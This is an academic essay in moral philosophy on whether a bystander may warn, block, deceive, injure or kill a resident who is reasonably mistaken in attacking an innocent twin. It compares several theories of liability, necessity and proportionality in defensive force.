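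Such a right can be useful even if the person bound by it may have no reason to respect it, partly because the holder can still demand compliance. Suppose Rayan sees on a security camera that Sam is opening the drawer, and tells him over an intercom that she has a right that he not read the diary. He may be confused, since he thinks she has just given him permission, but he can no longer simply carry on, because her demand has changed his evidence.

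Bruno holds that a demand is legitimate only if further inquiry would bear it out, so not every demand can justify itself in this way. If Rayan used the intercom to stop Sam reading a magazine story about her appearance on a reality show, Sam might hesitate, but on reflection he would find that her right to privacy does not cover the story.

The right also matters after the act. Suppose pranksters swap the signs on two cabins and I break into yours, reasonably believing I have just bought it. Once I find out, I owe you an explanation and probably some money for the damage. A perspectivist holds that I owe nothing until I have some evidence of the mistake, but you can give me that evidence by telling me.

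These answers are more reassuring in the diary case than in the resident's. If the twin shouts that he is not the killer, he gives her almost no new evidence, because the killer would say the same thing. She has no time to check, and no one can compensate him once he is dead. So his right is of little use to him unless someone else can act on it.

Bruno says little about third parties, but he considers a distinction between the reasons there *are* for Sam to leave the diary alone and the reasons Sam *has*, and notes that an adviser could appeal to the first kind. The same point seems to apply to a bystander who has to act rather than advise. The bystander knows about the twin's right, so it can give him a reason to act even though the resident doesn't know about it.

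The same approach might cover people who cannot help what they do. Bruno tentatively suggests that someone who enters your house under a hypnotic suggestion he cannot resist still infringes your rights. If so, the passengers who hold down the compulsive strangler are protecting his neighbour's right, even if it is not true that he ought to stop.

Bruno admits that his view departs substantially from how most people think about rights, but it still seems better than Zimmerman's. Bruno's view has the strange implication that the resident has no reason to respect a right she cannot know about. Zimmerman's has the stranger implication that the twin lost his right because the police warned her about his brother.

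### Van der Vossen's argument that the visitor is liable

Van der Vossen's *Uncertain Rights Against Defense* (2016) defends a view close to Zimmerman's but describes the result as liability. In his version of the doorway case, the resident, Annie, relies on a police warning about an escaped murderer. Van der Vossen concludes that the twin, Vince, is liable to her attack even though he is innocent.

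The argument starts from a relative of Jackson's drug case called Uncertain Rescue. Annie has evidence that Vince is about to set off a bomb that will kill at least a hundred innocent people. She can stop him in three ways:

- option A kills only Vince
- option B kills Vince and five of the innocent people
- option C kills Vince and ninety-five of them

She knows how to take option B, which would kill five innocent people. She can't tell which of the other two options is A, which would kill none, and which is C, which would kill ninety-five, and she has no time to find out. If she tries to take A, she has an even chance of killing ninety-five, or 47.5 innocent deaths on average. Clearly she ought to take B, even though she should take A going by the facts alone. Van der Vossen infers that what she ought to do depends on her "best bet" given her evidence.

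He then applies this to the doorway. Annie's best bet allows her to attack Vince, so it is false that she ought not to attack him. If attacking him wronged him, then, other things equal, she ought not to do it. So attacking him does not wrong him. She therefore breaches no duty to him, which means he has no right that she not attack and is, by definition, liable.

The weak step is the inference from "she may attack him" to "she does not wrong him". In Uncertain Rescue, Annie may kill five innocent people, but it would be odd to conclude that they have lost their right to life. More naturally, she justifiably infringes their rights to save the others. Van der Vossen adds "other things equal" to set aside cases like this, and Annie is indeed not saving a crowd when she attacks Vince at her door. But her ignorance might also make it permissible to infringe a right, as Bruno holds.

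Frowe holds that whether Annie may attack depends on her evidence, while Vince's liability depends on the facts. Van der Vossen objects that separating the two questions in this way breaks the match between rights and duties, since Vince would have a right that Annie had no duty to respect. Frowe could use Bruno's proposal to reply that Annie does have the duty, but it gives her no reason because she cannot know about it. This reply has its own drawback, but it keeps the match between rights and duties.

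In their reply, *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, Rivera-López and Venezia (2024) argue that liability depends on the facts, though permissibility may depend on evidence in some contexts. They point out that infringing a right can sometimes be permissible. They also note that liability depends on the facts under all the main theories, whether these focus on causing a threat, being responsible for it, being culpable, or failing to respect someone's moral status. In one of their examples, a customer reaches for his phone and a defender mistakenly believes he is about to execute her. They allow that the customer might in some circumstances be more responsible for the situation than the defender, but say that this would not affect the core of their argument.

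We may be able to keep what is attractive in van der Vossen's view without holding that Vince loses his right. In *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, Clark (2025) distinguishes losing a right from losing what usually comes with it, such as standing to complain or to claim compensation. His examples are people who seem threatening but aren't, such as a bluffer with an unloaded gun. Someone who feels that Vince could not fairly accuse Annie of anything might use this distinction to say that Vince has less to complain about but still has a right that others may protect.

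### What each view implies for the bystander

Van der Vossen thinks Vince may still defend himself. On his principle, it is part of my best bet that you are liable to my force if I justifiably believe either that you are about to do something that objectively violates rights, or that you have culpably acted in a way that would violate them if it succeeded. Vince knows that he is innocent, so he can justifiably believe that Annie is about to violate his rights, which makes her liable to him too. Van der Vossen calls this a tragedy in which each becomes liable to the other through no fault of their own. A third party who knows the truth may intervene for Vince, because Annie is liable to that person's force and Vince is not.

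The following table applies the views to the resident, the twin and the bystander. Each column shows whether the first person named has a right not to be killed by the second.

| View | Twin against resident | Twin against bystander | Resident against bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | No right, if shooting is best on her evidence | Right | Depends on the bystander's evidence |
| Van der Vossen | No right; he is liable | Right | No right; she is liable |
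| Bruno | Right, but it gives her no reason | Right, and it gives him a reason | Left open |
| Rivera-López and Venezia | Right | Right | Depends on the facts |

On all four views, the bystander may not kill the twin. The bystander knows that the twin is harmless, so his evidence does not weaken the twin's right against him. If he handed the resident a gun, he would presumably wrong the twin, even on views where she would not wrong the twin by firing it. But the twin's right not to be killed by the bystander does not establish a right to be saved by him, and even a right to be saved would not obviously extend to killing someone else.

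The views differ most about the resident's right against the bystander. Strawser (2023), in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, holds that someone is liable only if she violates the norms that apply to her given her own evidence, so the resident would not be liable to the bystander. Van der Vossen considers the evidence of the person using force and reaches the opposite conclusion. So even if liability depends on evidence, whether the resident is liable depends on whose evidence counts.

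Van der Vossen's answer would also let badly informed bystanders step in. A neighbour who had heard the same police warning would be justified in believing that Vince was about to attack Annie, so Vince would be liable to the neighbour too. The neighbour could then defend Annie while the informed bystander defended Vince. Littlejohn thinks this is a general fault of basing duties only on each person's information, because people can then fight each other while all doing as they should. He would add norms that depend on the facts and determine which party is in the wrong. These norms wouldn't stop the fight if nobody knew the relevant facts, but they would explain why the informed bystander should take Vince's side.

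### If the twin has no right against the resident

If Zimmerman or van der Vossen is correct that the twin has no right that the resident not shoot him, the bystander would need some other justification for harming the resident.

One option, which van der Vossen's principle follows, is to appeal to the right the twin *would* have if the resident knew more. He calls an act "objectively" rights-violating when it would violate someone's rights if the agent had all the relevant evidence. He adopts this definition to deal with soldiers tricked into attacking their innocent neighbours. The neighbours may surely fight back, although the soldiers are acting on good evidence. Van der Vossen says that a theory based only on the soldiers' evidence would leave out what matters, which is avoiding actual violations of rights. But on his own theory the soldiers, like Annie, violate no actual rights. It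 is hard to see why the resident should lose a right she does have because of a right the twin merely would have had. If the twin's innocence is what matters, it seems simpler to say that he has the right now.

The bystander could also justify stepping in by appealing to the harm it would prevent. People may break up a falling boulder to save someone, though nobody has rights against boulders. But the resident, unlike a boulder, has rights. Saving the twin's life is important enough to justify grabbing the resident's arm, and probably bruising her or breaking her wrist. It does not seem important enough to justify killing her, since saving one life by taking another falls short of a lesser-evil justification.

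A perspectivist who denies that the twin has a right against the resident can still explain why the bystander may push the gun aside, but will struggle to explain why he may shoot the resident. If the twin does have a right, as seems more plausible, the bystander would be preventing the resident from infringing it. He would still have to show that she has lost her own right not to be killed, and the twin's right does not establish that by itself.

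## Choosing among informing, blocking and harming the agent

Whether the resident has lost her right not to be killed matters only if the bystander is going to kill her or hurt her badly. He needs no theory of liability to shout "That's not him!" Once he has back the means that Bazargan's story denies him, his options run roughly from the cheapest to the costliest for the resident:

| Means | What it costs the resident | When the bystander may use it |
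|---|---|---|
| Tell her who the caller is | A moment's attention | He has good grounds for what he says |
| Warn the caller | Nothing | The caller can get away without provoking a shot |
| Block the shot harmlessly, for example by knocking the barrel up | Brief loss of control over her own body | Words would fail or come too late |
| Deceive her | A false belief, and perhaps resentment later | She would not believe the truth in time, and he cannot reach her |
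| Damage her property | Repairs, unless somebody else pays | Nothing gentler has a good enough chance, and the loss is small beside a life |
| Injure her | Pain, perhaps a lasting disability | Nothing gentler has a good enough chance, and the injury is proportionate |
| Kill her | Her life | Nothing gentler has a good enough chance, and she is liable to be killed or her death is the lesser evil |

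He doesn't have to try these one at a time. If he has two seconds, he should shout while he reaches for the barrel. Parts of the order are also debatable. A lie does no bodily harm, and some people would rather hear one than have a stranger grab their arm. But a lie gives her false evidence to judge by, and if she sees through it, she has less reason to believe him when he then tells the truth.

### Why telling comes first

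Telling the resident corrects her mistake. Warning the twin would burden her even less, but it puts the burden on a man who has done nothing wrong, and he may look guiltier if he suddenly runs than if he stands still.

Believable news also makes most of the disagreements about her act irrelevant. Shooting the caller was always wrong relative to the facts. Once she has good reason to think he is harmless, shooting him is also wrong relative to her evidence, and once she believes he is harmless, it is wrong relative to her beliefs. Zimmerman and van der Vossen can then agree with everyone else that he has a right not to be shot by her, because shooting him is no longer the best choice on her evidence. If she shoots anyway, she is no longer making an innocent mistake, and force against her is much easier to justify. If she dismisses the news for no good reason, shooting is permissible only relative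 to her beliefs, and it would be strange if her stubbornness gave her more protection from interference.

### When there is no time, no common language or no trust

Mill's bridge is the classic case of having no time to warn someone. In *On Liberty*, Mill says anyone may seize an unsuspecting traveller who is about to cross a bridge, but only if the bridge is already known to be unsafe. If there is only a danger that the traveller will come to harm, Mill thinks others should just warn him, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. He makes exceptions for children and for people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think properly.

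Mill's traveller endangers only himself, and he may decide how much his errand is worth to him. The resident has no similar authority over the risk to the twin. Mill's reason for requiring certainty therefore does not apply to her case, and a bystander who thinks the caller is very probably harmless may be allowed to knock the barrel of her gun up. If she remains unconvinced after he explains himself, he does not have to hand the gun back right away. However, someone who seizes the traveller is protecting the person he seizes, while the bystander is protecting somebody else, and if he is wrong about the caller, the resident may be killed.

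When the bystander and the agent share no language, blocking can be a way of informing. Bruno's doctor is about to inject Fang with the penicillin that will kill her, and cannot understand anything Fang says. A friend who catches the doctor's wrist, points at the vial and shakes his head does the doctor almost no harm and gives her some evidence that something is wrong with the drug.

Distrust is harder to deal with. A bystander who truthfully shouts "The killer has a twin!" might be taken for an accomplice. Walen (2004), in *Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible*, considers a case in which Ben is seconds away from killing Ana unjustly. Charlie does not know this, but wants to shoot Ben for murderous reasons of his own. Deborah knows about the threat to Ana and has time to shout only one word. Walen thinks she may shout "Shoot!", even though Charlie would act impermissibly by shooting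 because he intends murder.

Charlie might obey her shout because he trusts her orders, as a police officer trusts a partner who barks at him in a certain tone. Her order would then give him a good reason to act, and she would be at fault if she had no good grounds for it. Or the shout might just tip him into acting when he is undecided, which makes it more like a shove. Walen thinks even that can be acceptable, and compares it to pushing someone so that his weight throws a switch, which saves a life and leaves him with a few bruises.

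A bystander who shouts "Don't shoot!" is in a better position than Deborah, because he is urging someone with decent motives to hold back. If he is the resident's brother, his order is itself evidence, so he doesn't need to explain about twins. If he is a stranger, he may only startle her, which is dangerous when her finger is on a trigger.

Walen's comparison with a shove may also help us judge lies. The lie "That's my husband!" is easier to believe than the truth about the twin. Like a shove, it bypasses her judgement, but it does her little harm and gets her to do what she would want to do if she knew the facts. If the bystander is mistaken, the lie is riskier than an honest claim because it gives her no hint of what he might have got wrong.

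Deborah's case also bears on the argument from intervention, which infers that an agent acts impermissibly if a third party may forcibly stop her. Walen is responding to a similar inference by Judith Jarvis Thomson, that an agent may perform an act if a third party may encourage it. If Walen is right, Deborah may encourage an act that Charlie may not perform, so we should be wary of both inferences.

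### How necessity ranks the means

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the necessity requirement means that defenders must rank the available means and use only the one ranked highest. Ranking them by harm alone ignores their chances of success. Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) describes a defender who can either disarm his attacker, breaking her rib, with a 0.5 chance of saving his own life, or shoot her dead, with a 0.9 chance. If he always had to choose the least harmful option that might work, he would have to try disarming her even if that had only a 0.1 chance of saving him. If he could maximise his chances whenever the harm was proportionate, he could kill her even if disarming her had a 0.85 chance.

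Lazar instead compares options in pairs. The more harmful option is necessary only if the extra protection it gives the victims justifies the extra harm it risks. He weights the harms morally, so that harm to an attacker counts for less than harm to someone uninvolved. For example, suppose one option inflicts 10 units of weighted harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 15 to avert 14. The second option is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units to avert only four more.

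Suppose that knocking the barrel up has a 70 per cent chance of saving the twin and does not hurt the resident, while shooting her has a 95 per cent chance and certainly kills her. On a simple comparison of weighted losses, the extra 25 percentage points justify shooting her only if her death counts for less than a quarter as much as his. This might be true of a murderer, but it is very hard to believe about a woman who has made a reasonable mistake. If the bystander could not reach the barrel and a shout had a 5 per cent chance of working, the same comparison would favour shooting her if her death counted for less than nine-tenths as much as his, so whether she is liable would matter a great deal.

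Philosophers also disagree about whether necessity depends on the facts or the evidence. Montague, in *Defending Defensive Targeted Killings*, holds that a defensive killing is permissible only if it is in fact the only way to avoid an innocent person's death. On his view, if an attack is going to fail anyway, nobody may kill the attacker to stop it, however dangerous it looks. The defender's reasonable beliefs affect only whether he is to blame.

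Lazar considers a defender who shoots and kills an attacker, but could not have known that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier. Given the facts, the killing was unnecessary, but most people would not say that the defender did anything impermissible. Lazar adds that in almost every real case, a bullet in exactly the right place would have disabled the attacker without killing her. If permissibility depends on the facts, lethal defence is almost never permissible, though it might often be excusable. Lazar thinks this argument reaches pacifism too quickly, and he focuses on the evidence instead, without claiming that the fact-relative standard is mistaken.

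The evidence standard suits the bystander, who can act only on what he knows. But the resident can appeal to it too, because as far as she can tell, nothing gentler than shooting would stop the killer. The bystander uses two standards if he condemns her shot on the facts but defends his own by what he reasonably believed. If he kills her and then finds that her gun was unloaded, Montague would have to say that he acted impermissibly but blamelessly. An objectivist would have said the same about her if she had killed the twin.

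The resident's innocence gives her a stronger complaint about unnecessary force. Uwe Steinhoff argues in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition* that innocent aggressors forfeit only their right against necessary defence, while culpable aggressors also forfeit some rights against unnecessary defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise suggests that the twin wrongs the resident if he kills her when he could just step aside.

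It also describes Jonas Haeg's proposal that defence against blameless people is harder to justify if the defender's own earlier choices left no gentler option. On this view, if a bystander learned about the twin at noon, told nobody and arrived after dark with a rifle, the fact that only the rifle would work by then is not enough to justify using it.

### When several people could step in

The bystander might only be able to shoot, while someone else could stop the threat more gently. *Necessity and Other-Defence* distinguishes two ways of applying the necessity requirement in such cases. On an agent-centred view, each person compares only his own options. On a target-centred view, which the paper defends, the person posing the threat should suffer no more than the least harm anyone could use to avert it.

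In the paper's example, a careful driver's car veers towards a pedestrian after a freak accident. The pedestrian can save himself only by throwing a grenade, which would kill the driver. Someone else can and will press a button that raises spike strips, which would stop the car and only injure the driver. On the agent-centred view, the pedestrian may throw the grenade, because it is the least harmful thing *he* can do. That seems wrong, because defensive harm is meant to avert a threat, so it shouldn't matter who averts it.

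Suppose the resident's son is standing behind her and could pull her arm down. If he will do so, it is wrong for the bystander across the street to shoot her. If the bystander cannot tell whether the son will act, shooting may be permissible given the bystander's evidence, even if it is wrong given the facts. But the paper suggests that people in this position may have a duty to get the person who can intervene less harmfully to act, unless that would be unreasonably burdensome. So if there is time, the bystander should at least shout "Grab her arm!" before he fires.

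The bystander may not be able to wait long to see whether it works. The paper allows that people under threat must sometimes accept extra risk while a gentler rescuer makes up his mind, but mainly when somebody could compensate them for the injury they face. Nobody can compensate the twin for his death, and by waiting the bystander would be risking someone else's life.

This form of necessity compares ways of averting the same threat. Kieran Oberman would also call killing someone to save a life unnecessary if one could save a different life with less harm. The paper's reply is that when the attackers are liable, giving each innocent victim an equal chance may matter more than sparing the attackers. But if the bystander could use the same minute to pull a child out of a pond instead, Oberman's view seems more attractive, because the person the bystander would otherwise kill is blameless.

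### When stepping in is a duty

According to *Necessity and Other-Defence*, philosophers typically think that a person's right not to be harmed gives others duties to help him as well as duties not to harm him. If so, a bystander who could save the twin with a sentence and says nothing fails in a duty to him. So does a bystander who could knock the barrel up without too much danger and doesn't. In one of the paper's cases, a man stuck on a trolley track may not save himself by diverting the trolley into five people, but a third party who can easily send it where it will only bruise someone must do so.

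A gentle intervention may also protect the resident. If the twin is armed and would otherwise shoot the resident in self-defence, the bystander can save them both by pushing her gun aside, which gives him another reason to do it.

It is much less plausible that he has a duty to kill her. In *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, Brownlee (2019) thinks that requiring people to become killers for an attacker's sake would ask too much of them. She notes that Cécile Fabre defends a duty to kill on behalf of victims in some circumstances. Such a duty is hard to extend to the resident while it is unclear whether killing her is permissible.

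### Stopping the agent for her own sake

Brownlee's main claim is that we can owe it to an attacker to stop him. She argues that doing something terrible is bad for the person who does it, even if he never suffers for it. She takes from Philippa Foot the example of Frederick and Rosemary West, who committed murders undetected for years. We would not say that people who unwittingly made this easier had benefited the Wests. Brownlee concludes that an attacker needs moral help, and that others have a duty to provide it when they can do so without undue burden.

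To separate what we owe the attacker from what we owe the victim, Brownlee imagines that Bo unjustifiably attacks Ali, who is suicidal and could stop him without seriously hurting him. Brownlee thinks Ali still owes it to Bo not to let him kill her. This duty is *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and it covers only force that does not debilitate him. If Ali could stop Bo only with debilitating or lethal force, she may use it for his sake but does not have to.

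Brownlee explicitly includes attackers who make credible mistakes. For example, Bo might have wandered onto a film set and taken Ali's prop gun for a real one. Brownlee rejects the objection that an innocent attacker has less need of moral help, because people who do terrible things with an excuse still have every reason to hate their moral situation. Brownlee cites dilemmas such as *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother has to choose which of her children will die.

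This reply is less convincing in the resident's case. A mother in that dilemma knows what she is choosing, while the resident does not know that she is about to kill an innocent man. The example of the Wests suggests that moral corruption is bad for people, but a reasonable mistake does not corrupt anyone. Perspectivists would also deny that the resident's attack is unjustified, and if they are right, Brownlee's argument does not apply to her.

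If everyone believes the dead man was the killer and the resident never learns the truth, her life may still have gone slightly worse, because she cared about not killing innocent people and killed one. But this seems a much smaller misfortune than becoming a murderer. More often she would find out and have to live with what she had done, and perhaps stand trial for it.

When the bystander pushes the gun aside, he can reasonably say that he did it partly for her, and if he stood by, she could later ask him why. Killing her for her own sake would be much stranger. Brownlee supports the idea that lethal force can help an attacker with a scene from the film *Gandhi*, in which a man is in torment because he has murdered a child in revenge. The resident, by contrast, would be grieving over a mistake, and most people would presumably rather live with that grief than die to avoid it. If the bystander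 may kill her, the reason must be what he may do for the twin.

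## Deciding how much harm may be done to the mistaken agent

Suppose neither a warning nor a shove would work, and the bystander can save the twin only by seriously injuring or killing the resident. Defensive force must be necessary and also proportionate, meaning that its harm must not be excessive compared with the good it achieves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower. Victoria has to put up with the slap, even though Angela is to blame for it.

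McMahan distinguishes two tests of proportionality. *Narrow* proportionality limits how much harm a liable person is liable to. *Wide* proportionality limits lesser-evil justifications for harming people who are not liable. The narrow test is much more permissive. Someone may kill several members of a gang to survive their attempt to murder him, but he may kill an uninvolved person only to save many more lives. What the bystander may do to the resident therefore depends largely on which test applies to her, and theories of liability disagree about which one does.

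### Three agents who are not to blame

Philosophers often compare the resident with two other agents. One is a conscientious driver, who keeps her car in good repair and drives carefully. On her way to the cinema, a mechanical failure sends the car towards a child playing in a front garden. The other is a phone user. Somebody has secretly rigged her phone so that answering the next call will set off a bomb and kill an innocent person.

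Each of the three acts permissibly on her evidence, and each will kill someone unless a bystander stops her. But only the resident intends to kill. The three also differ in what they could have foreseen. The resident knows that shooting people is dangerous, and the driver knows that even careful drivers occasionally kill pedestrians. The phone user has no more reason to worry about her phone than anyone else has to worry about theirs.

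### McMahan's account: responsibility without blame

McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm, whether or not the agent is to blame for it. Otsuka, who holds a similar view, says that responsibility requires a sound mind, control over one's actions and awareness that they are dangerous. The resident and the driver meet these conditions, so the bystander may kill either of them if nothing else will save the victim. The phone user does not, because she is unaware that she is doing anything dangerous.

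The argument for this account appeals to fairness. Somebody has to suffer a harm that cannot be divided, and the driver chose to take a risk for her own benefit while the child did not. McMahan thinks even a slight difference in responsibility can settle who should suffer it. In a passage quoted in Christie's *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, McMahan compares the unlucky driver to a gambler who leaves the casino with losses while others leave with winnings.

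Christie replies that a gambler knows what he stands to lose. The driver knows that she might hit someone, but she does not know that she would then lose her right not to be killed, because philosophers still disagree about that. In his other article, Christie adds that people can stay out of casinos, but they can avoid ever using defensive force only by becoming pacifists, which might get them killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the doorway case in which the wanted man murders children and the resident's child is at home. On her evidence she is *required* to shoot, so it is hard to say that she chose to gamble.

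Kimberly Ferzan argues that in the ordinary version, the resident gambles with her own life if she doesn't shoot. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers that gambling with one's own life is different from gambling with somebody else's. By shooting, the resident shifts a risk from herself onto a man who may be innocent, so it is fair for her to bear some of the harm if he is. This seems right, but bearing some of the harm is much less than being killed.

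The case of the phone user raises another problem for McMahan. The chance that her phone is a detonator is tiny but not zero, and the driver's chance of killing someone on any one trip is also very small. The encyclopedia entry suggests that the two cases differ only in degree, yet on McMahan's account the bystander may kill the driver but not the phone user. Bazargan would say that only driving is a risky *type* of act, but he admits in a footnote that the answer depends on how we describe the act. Driving has a non-negligible chance of killing someone, but the chance that this well-maintained car will fail and hit a child in this garden is negligible.

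One could avoid the problem by holding all three agents liable, as Judith Jarvis Thomson's account does. On her account, people are liable whenever they are about to violate someone's right, even if they have no control over it. But this also implies that a person blown down a well by the wind violates the rights of the man she lands on, which few philosophers accept.

### Ferzan's account: only the blameworthy are liable

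Ferzan holds that only people who are culpable for a threat are liable to defensive harm. None of the three agents is culpable, so the bystander may harm them only if he meets the wide test, and saving one life does not justify killing someone who is not liable. This account is appealing because the driver has done everything that could reasonably be morally required of her, and it seems harsh to say she has lost her right to life because a part broke.

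Many philosophers think the account protects mistaken agents too much. It seems to forbid even the twin to kill the resident. Christie, who defends the account, replies that the twin may be permitted to give his own life extra weight. The bystander could not appeal to that permission, but Christie doubts that people's intuitions are as clear about third parties as they are about self-defence.

Christie also suspects that people who think the resident may be killed are tacitly blaming her. Even in Quong's version, where the authorities have warned her about the killer, she could have kept the door locked, and it seems rash to lunge at a man for resembling a description when he has shown no weapon.

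Quong has a case like van der Vossen's tricked soldiers, but with third parties. Peacekeepers who know the truth can stop the soldiers from attacking civilians only by killing the soldiers. Quong thinks the peacekeepers should do so, even if they kill significantly more soldiers than the number of civilians they save. Christie answers that most people think soldiers' lives should be put at risk before civilians', and that peacekeepers have a special duty to protect civilians. That seems a good reply. Bazargan notes that if several conscientious drivers were each about to run over the same pedestrian, virtually everyone would agree that it was wrong to kill them all. So Quong's intuition about the soldiers probably depends on their being soldiers.

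Another argument against Ferzan comes from compensation. Bazargan uses a case like Feinberg's, in which an injured walker breaks into a cabin for bandages, to argue that people who have done nothing wrong can be liable to *some* losses. Ferzan's defenders could reply that such people are liable only to pay afterwards, not to be stopped by force beforehand. Bazargan explains that the owner may not stop the walker because the walker would die without the bandages. There is no comparable reason to let the resident shoot, since killing the twin does no good.

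Christie rejects a similar argument by Quong. He points out that countries have different laws on when blameless people must pay for damage, and nobody thinks this immoral. He also notes that people can insure themselves against having to pay, but not against becoming liable to be killed. These points show that owing money is very different from losing one's right to life, but they do not establish the claim Ferzan's account requires, that blameless people are never liable to any defensive harm.

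### Quong's account: treating someone as if he had no right

Quong treats the resident differently from the driver. On his "moral status" account, a person is liable if her act is permissible on her evidence only because that evidence indicates that someone else lacks a right he in fact has. The resident may shoot, on her evidence, only because the man at the door appears to have forfeited his right to life. However reasonable her mistake, she treats him as if he had no such right, and Quong thinks this makes her liable to be killed.

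The driver makes no such mistake. Quong argues that everyone benefits so much from careful driving that no one has a right that others refrain from it, so the driver can set off for the cinema without assuming that anyone lacks a right. Critics object that the benefits of ambulances and deliveries cannot justify someone else's trip to the cinema. If Quong is right, the driver is not liable, and by the same reasoning neither is the phone user. On Quong's view, the driver's victim may still kill her in self-defence, but a bystander may not kill her.

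The account has an odd result if we change the resident's evidence. Suppose it misleadingly indicates that the caller is an innocent man whom somebody has drugged into attacking her. Quong thinks that people may kill even innocent attackers to save themselves, so her evidence permits her to shoot, but it doesn't indicate that the caller lacks any right. Quong accepts that she is then not liable. The bystander may therefore no longer kill the resident to save the twin, even though the twin is as innocent as before and her shot would still kill him.

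Christie argues that the account also lets some culpable people off. In his cases, Albert can divert a moving trolley onto a side track, where it will kill Betty.

- In one case, Albert thinks that the trolley will hit five people. If he had looked properly, he would have seen that an obstacle would stop it before it reached them. He diverts it, negligently killing Betty.
- In another, the evidence is the same, but Albert diverts the trolley because he hates Betty, knowing that he shouldn't.
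- The third is the earlier case in which Albert's evidence, though misleading, supports diverting the trolley to save five people, but he diverts it only out of hatred.

In the first two cases, Albert's act is impermissible given his evidence. Quong says that people who perform such acts are liable because the acts could be permissible only if the victims lacked rights. Christie replies that this is false of Albert's act. If the evidence had shown that diverting the trolley would save five people, Albert could have had a lesser-evil justification for diverting it, even though Betty would still have had her right to life.

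The third case is worse for Quong. Albert's evidence permits him to divert the trolley and does not indicate that Betty lacks any right. On Quong's account, Albert is therefore not liable, even though he is trying to murder her, and a bystander who knew everything, including his motive, would have to treat him like the conscientious driver. On Ferzan's account, Albert is liable in all three cases.

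According to the encyclopedia entry, David Clark raises two related objections. The first is that people can become liable through mistakes about whether they are endangering anyone, not only through mistakes about rights. The second is that Quong cannot hold people liable when they wrongly believe they have a lesser-evil justification, because someone who acts on such a justification accepts that her victim has a right.

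Quong (2023), in *The Morality of Defensive Force*, replied to Christie and two other critics. One possible repair to the account is to say that people are also liable if they culpably threaten others, whatever their evidence permits. This would make Albert liable but give up Quong's claim that people become liable *only* by treating others as if they lacked rights. It also would not change the verdict in the case of the drugged caller, since that resident is not culpable.

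In another of Christie's cases, Albert is about to press a button on his phone. Betty, a bystander, knows that this will set off a bomb and kill someone, and she can stop him only by killing him. Someone with an advanced degree in electronics could see that the phone might be a detonator. On Quong's account, Albert may be liable only if he has such a degree, because only then is the danger foreseeable to him. Betty has never met him, so she cannot tell whether he has one.

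Christie concedes that the culpability account faces a similar difficulty. So does McMahan's account, which makes liability depend on whether the agent knew that her act was dangerous. A bystander may know much more than the agent about what will happen and still know too little about the agent herself to say whether she is liable.

### Bazargan's sums

Bazargan agrees with McMahan that responsibility is the basis of liability, but thinks it draconian that someone who is barely responsible should be liable to be killed. On his account, liability depends on how responsible the agent is. Someone who is 100 per cent responsible for a harm is fully culpable for it, while a man thrown onto somebody else by a tornado is 0 per cent responsible. Bazargan puts the resident and the driver between 5 and 10 per cent. The phone user is not even minimally responsible. Bazargan says the numbers are only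 illustrative, and that responsibility can at best be measured coarsely.

Suppose that the agent is 5 per cent responsible for a threatened death. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. She is liable to as much defensive harm as someone who is fully culpable for threatening a harm 5 per cent as bad as death. Bazargan suggests a broken wrist as an example of such a harm.
2. A fully culpable attacker is liable to more harm than he threatens. If full culpability multiplies liability by ten, the agent is liable to 10 × 5 per cent, or 50 per cent, of the harm of being killed.
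3. Suppose that what is at stake is 60 years of life. Her liability covers the equivalent of 30 years, so a lesser-evil justification has to cover the other 30.
4. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If the harm averted has to be ten times as great as the harm done, killing her would have to save 300 years of life.

Her victim has only 60 years to lose. Even if the harm averted had to be only five times as great, killing her would have to save 150 years. So liability and an ordinary lesser-evil justification, even together, do not permit killing her.

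This way of calculating liability is less restrictive than it looks. With the same multiplier, an agent who is 10 per cent responsible is liable to 100 per cent of the harm of death, and no lesser-evil justification is needed. In his 2016 chapter, Bazargan says the resident is more responsible than the driver because she chooses to kill someone intentionally. If the driver is 5 per cent responsible and the resident 10 per cent, the driver is liable to half the harm of death and the resident is liable to be killed. These figures are made up, but Bazargan's claim that neither agent is liable to be killed depends on the figures not being much higher.

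Quong also objects to the idea that liability varies with culpability. In one of his examples, which the encyclopedia entry describes, Dave and Eric each set out to mug somebody, but Eric is under mild pressure from someone else. Quong finds it hard to believe that people may use more force against Dave than against Eric. His view is plausible for the two muggers, but it is less plausible that the conscientious driver is liable to as much harm as someone who runs over a child on purpose.

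### The discount

To avoid the result that killing the resident would have to save 300 years of life, Bazargan proposes that harm to the agent beyond what she is liable to should count for less than the harm she would otherwise do to her victim. He does not say how much less. With his figures, the resident's remaining 30 years would have to count as no more than six, a discount of at least 80 per cent. If the harm averted had to be only five times as great, the discount would still have to be 60 per cent.

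Bazargan justifies the discount by appealing to fairness between the two people. Neither the resident nor the twin is liable to be killed, so either death would be unfair. But if the twin dies, he suffers a second unfairness, because he bears the harm while somebody more responsible for it escapes unharmed. The resident would not suffer this if the bystander killed her.

An obvious objection is that the discount counts the resident's responsibility twice, because it has already been used to decide how much harm she is liable to. Bazargan replies that the two steps serve separate purposes. The first determines how much harm she is liable to, whoever else is involved, and the second compares her with the twin, given that one of them must die.

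This reply seems right, and the account has other advantages. It explains why the bystander may not kill several conscientious drivers to save one pedestrian. On McMahan's account each driver is liable, so it is hard to see why killing several would be worse than killing one. McMahan says that each driver suffers more than her fair share of the harm, and that these "residual" injustices add up. Bazargan answers that if a driver is liable to the whole harm, killing her does her no injustice. On his own account, killing a driver infringes her right, so the infringements can add up until they outweigh the pedestrian's life. With a discount of exactly 80 per cent, the bystander could kill one driver but not two, and with 90 per cent he could kill two but not three.

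These advantages support combining liability with a lesser-evil justification, but they don't show that the discount should be so large. Responsibility can reasonably break a tie between two people the bystander could save. If he could pull only one of them out of a river, he could reasonably choose the one who had not caused the accident. But the tenfold requirement exists because killing is much worse than failing to save, and Bazargan needs a difference of 5 percentage points in responsibility to cancel most of that requirement's effect.

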